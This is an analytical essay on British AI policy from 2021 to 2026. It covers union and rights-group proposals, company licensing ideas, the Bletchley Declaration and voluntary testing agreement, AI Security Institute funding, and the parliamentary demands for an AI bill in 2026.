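In a 2021 manifesto on AI at work, the TUC proposed that employers be legally required to consult unions before using high-risk AI, and that workers have the right to ask a person to review a machine's decision about them. In September 2023 it set up a taskforce to turn such ideas into a bill, which it published in April 2024. Under the bill, employers would have had to assess the risks and consult their staff before using software to choose people for redundancy. Anyone the software selected could have asked for an explanation and for a person to reconsider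 the decision.

The frontier companies did not share a single policy agenda. In May 2023, Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI both proposed requiring developers to have a licence for the most capable models. Meta, meanwhile, was releasing its models for other people to build on.

Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, discussed licensing in more detail in a July 2023 paper on frontier regulation. They wanted governments and experts to agree safety standards, such as a risk assessment and outside scrutiny before release. Developers would have to tell a regulator about the models they were building, and the regulator would have powers to enforce the standards. It might require a licence to release a frontier model, or even to train one. They acknowledged that licensing could hold back competition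 and invite regulatory capture. They also noted that their employers did not necessarily support the plan.

Some existential-risk groups wanted to go further. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that later attended the summit, called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, with governments imposing it if companies would not agree. It then proposed compulsory outside audits, controls on access to computing power, and legal liability for harm.

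Many open-source developers feared rules of this kind. On the eve of the summit, Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, published a statement whose signatories argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can examine the models. They warned that the wrong regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. Start-ups and their investors also wanted more funding and stronger competition policy.

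The table compares these aims with what each group had by the end of 2023. It simplifies, because no group was unanimous.

| Group | Main aims | Position at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Unions and rights groups | Legal rights over AI at work, enforceable protection from biased decisions, an equal say | International recognition of bias, privacy and human rights as problems; no new legal rights; no union at the summit |
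| Frontier companies | Cooperation with governments on safety; for some, licences for the most capable models | Voluntary testing, no licences, and seats at both days of the summit |
| Start-ups and open-source developers | Freedom to publish models, more funding, stronger competition policy | No new limits on publishing models; no explicit competition aim in AI policy |
| Existential-risk groups | Safety research and, for many, compulsory audits, licences or a pause | A well-funded public testing body and an international declaration; no compulsory audits, licences or pause |

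No group obtained a binding rule. This was a defeat for the unions and many existential-risk groups, because their main proposals needed legislation, but it was close to the best available result for a company that wanted to keep releasing models. Access to ministers alone does not explain who did well, since open-source developers benefited in the same way despite having much less access than OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

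### What the Bletchley Declaration promised

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, does not mention extinction or existential risk. Its strongest warning is of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

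The Bletchley Declaration, the summit's main document, discussed everyday harms before the dangers of frontier AI. It said that AI already in use in housing, employment, education, health and justice also poses significant risks. It called issues including fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight "critically important" and affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them. The criticism that the summit ignored present harms therefore does not fairly apply to the declaration.

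The signatories mostly welcomed work in existing international bodies on everyday harms, but for frontier risks they set an agenda of shared scientific research and national policies, agreed to support a research network, and arranged to meet again in 2024. Unions could quote the declaration in their campaigns, but it gave them no new process for pressing their case. It mentions employment only as a field in which people use AI, and it does not mention workers or unions.

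Each country remained free to choose its own rules, even on frontier risks. The signatories agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which echoed the title of the British white paper. The government thus kept its preference for light regulation after it became interested in catastrophic risks, and the international text reflected that preference.

### What the companies agreed to

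The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the terms of the testing agreement reached on the summit's second day. It lists ten names from industry: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The usual count is nine companies because Google owns Google DeepMind. Ten countries and the European Union took part, but China, which had signed the declaration the day before, did not.

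The participants acknowledged that it was important to test the next generation of models together, and that the risks must be assessed rigorously before and after release. They expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. But they did not specify when a company should hand over a model, how much access testers should have, or what would happen if they found something dangerous. A company could let officials examine a model for a few days, learn that it gave hackers useful help, and release it anyway without breaking the agreement.

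Governments were to ensure outside testing of models "developed within their countries". Most of the nine companies were American, so this wording gave the main responsibility to the US government rather than the UK's. Britain remained responsible for protecting people from models released in the country, but it gained no new power to do so.

In a press release, the UK government said the agreement moved responsibility for judging safety away from "sitting solely with the companies". This was fair as a statement of principle, since the companies had accepted that governments should have a role. The tests were to cover "significant societal harms" as well as national security, which left room for some of the rights groups' concerns.

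Voluntary testing started slowly. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not yet given the British institute access to models before release. By the end of that year, however, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Vice President Kamala Harris had announced the creation of the American institute on the summit's first day, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* from the think tank CSIS. Voluntary testing was therefore more than a public relations exercise, though it required little of the companies and they could stop when they liked.

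### Money without legislation

Five days after the summit, the King's Speech set out the government's planned laws for the coming session of Parliament. It contained no AI bill, either for frontier models or for AI at work.

Ministers directed most of the new money to testing, mainly through the roughly £400 million planned for the institute. In February 2024 they offered existing regulators £10 million to improve their technical skills. The comparison is inexact, because regulators already had their own budgets and testing frontier models takes expensive computing.

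That investment was the main gain for people worried about extreme risks, and the unions gained nothing comparable. The investment has lasted, and by 2026 the institute's annual budget was about eight times the $10 million allocated to its American equivalent, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Company influence or a dislike of regulation

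The government had decided against early legislation in March 2023, two months before Sunak met the three chief executives, so AI companies didn't need to persuade it to keep the law as it was. One would therefore expect weak rules whether or not the companies had captured the policy.

Licensing is a difficult test of regulatory capture because nobody outside the companies knows how much they wanted it. Ministers turned down what was publicly Altman and Microsoft's main proposal. That was a defeat for the companies if they were sincere, but not if they wanted credit for suggesting rules they never expected to face. The critics' prediction that companies would use safety rules to "pull up the drawbridge" is easier to judge. Britain created no new legal barrier for small developers in 2023, so that prediction failed.

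Many of the same companies lobbied in Brussels, where the technology industry spent heavily, but the EU still passed an AI Act with binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. The comparison with Britain has limits, since the EU had been working on its law since 2021. France and Germany also tried to weaken the rules on models in late 2023, partly to protect their own companies. Still, the comparison suggests that the British government's existing views mattered at least as much as pressure from companies.

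Companies may have influenced what the policy covered more than how strict it was. A minister who already disliked regulation had little reason to resist a plan that relied on cooperation, and a company had little reason to oppose tests it could refuse, so neither had to persuade the other.

An invitation to the summit would probably not have given the TUC a law on AI at work. Six existential-risk groups were at Bletchley Park and some of their staff worked in the taskforce, yet they did not obtain compulsory audits or licences. The rights groups that attended obtained no more legislation than the excluded unions. An invitation might have led to concessions that were easier for ministers to make, such as a mention of workers in the declaration, or early research on how employers use chatbots to assess job applicants.

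### The House of Lords report and the government's reply

The House of Lords committee that criticised ministers' narrow view of safety published its report on 2 February 2024. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee expected Britain to fall behind its competitors, lose international influence and become dependent on foreign technology companies unless ministers changed the balance. It thought existential risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years.

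On balance, this supported the critics, but it was closer to what start-ups wanted than to what unions wanted. The committee worried about missed growth as well as harm. It warned of a growing danger of regulatory capture but did not conclude that companies already controlled policy.

The government's response did not satisfy the committee. In her letter to Michelle Donelan, which Wired-Gov dates to 2 May 2024, Baroness Stowell repeated the committee's concerns about competition and capture. She also called the government's position on copyrighted material "inadequate and deteriorating", according to Computer Weekly. Writers and artists, whose work companies use to train models, had thus also gained little from the policy. Sunak called an election later in May, and Labour was in power when the House of Lords debated the report that November.

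### The bill that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. This was closer to what many existential-risk groups had asked for than anything Sunak had done. The King's Speech of July 2024 said the government would seek to legislate but did not include an AI bill.

In 2025 a witness told a parliamentary committee that the consultation on the bill was rumoured to have been delayed until the following year. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT, let alone the wider range of current risks. If so, even the promised law would have kept the division between future and current risks that critics had objected to in 2023.

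The Guardian, citing unnamed sources, reported two reasons for the delay. In February 2025 it said ministers wanted to align with President Trump's administration, which opposed strict regulation. In June it said they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The first reason is consistent with companies influencing British policy through the US government, but it also suggests that a British government might hesitate to regulate American companies even if they had not lobbied it.

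The emphasis of the international summits changed too. At the May 2024 summit in Seoul, which Britain co-hosted, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks and to say what level of danger they would consider intolerable. These promises were again voluntary. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, public benefit and work. India followed with an AI Impact Summit in 2026.

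The broader agenda was in some ways what the open letter's signatories had wanted. But Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration, whose priorities included the future of work. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Sunak and his advisers had been out of power for seven months by then, so their interest in extinction risk cannot explain the refusal.

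### Sunak's jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic

In October 2025 it emerged that Sunak had become a senior adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. Both companies had taken part in the testing agreement. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then advised former ministers on new jobs, told him not to lobby the government for either company until July 2026, two years after he left office. It also told him not to use privileged information from his time as prime minister or advise the companies on British government contracts. He said he would give his pay to a charity he founded with his wife.

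The committee could not enforce its advice, and the government abolished it that same month. But, as with Clifford's move to Anthropic, a later job does not show what happened in 2023. Companies hire former prime ministers for their contacts, reputation and knowledge of government, whatever they did in office. Sunak had also become an adviser to Goldman Sachs in July 2025, and that job is not evidence that he designed his AI policy to benefit banks.

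### The demands for a law in 2026

By 2026 parliamentary committees were asking for laws on both kinds of risk. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. Its examples included software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and facial recognition in public places. The committee thought developers could too easily pass liability to the organisations using their systems, even though those organisations often have less power to prevent harm.

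Proposals from the Joint Committee on Human Rights would meet several of the demands that unions and rights groups made in 2023. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of its report, asks for prior approval of some high-risk systems, bans on others, and stronger protections against the misuse of automated decisions. It also says that having a person in the process is not enough to make human involvement meaningful.

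The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, was also campaigning to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support him, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Sobel evidently saw no need to choose between tackling discrimination and preventing catastrophe, and ministers had given neither campaign the law it wanted.

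Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, explained his reluctance at the Labour conference that autumn. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer specialising in AI, said Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that copies work without permission may face a civil claim from its owner, but copyright law does not forbid anyone to build a powerful model. It also offers little protection from models trained abroad and sold in Britain.

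On 18 November a Commons committee examined what the voluntary system still lacked. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to inspect models, require incident reports and stop a release. The committee praised the AI Security Institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The 2023 agreement had left the same weaknesses.

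Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, addressed the subject on 30 November. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, said AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of his evidence to senior MPs. Burnham read from a letter in which the institute said that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though this remained highly uncertain. He credited Sunak with founding the institute.

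Burnham proposed four principles: human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He had discussed the dangers with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and told MPs that his intervention had come partly from conversations with the companies. Frontier companies therefore still had direct access to the prime minister. Burnham said some people in the industry were now asking governments to step in, so the companies were not necessarily using this access to seek lighter rules.

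The government promised a Cabinet committee on AI and, during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) includes only one bill, on cyber security, which would place duties on essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. Burnham asked AI developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent testing, but he announced no law requiring them to accept it.
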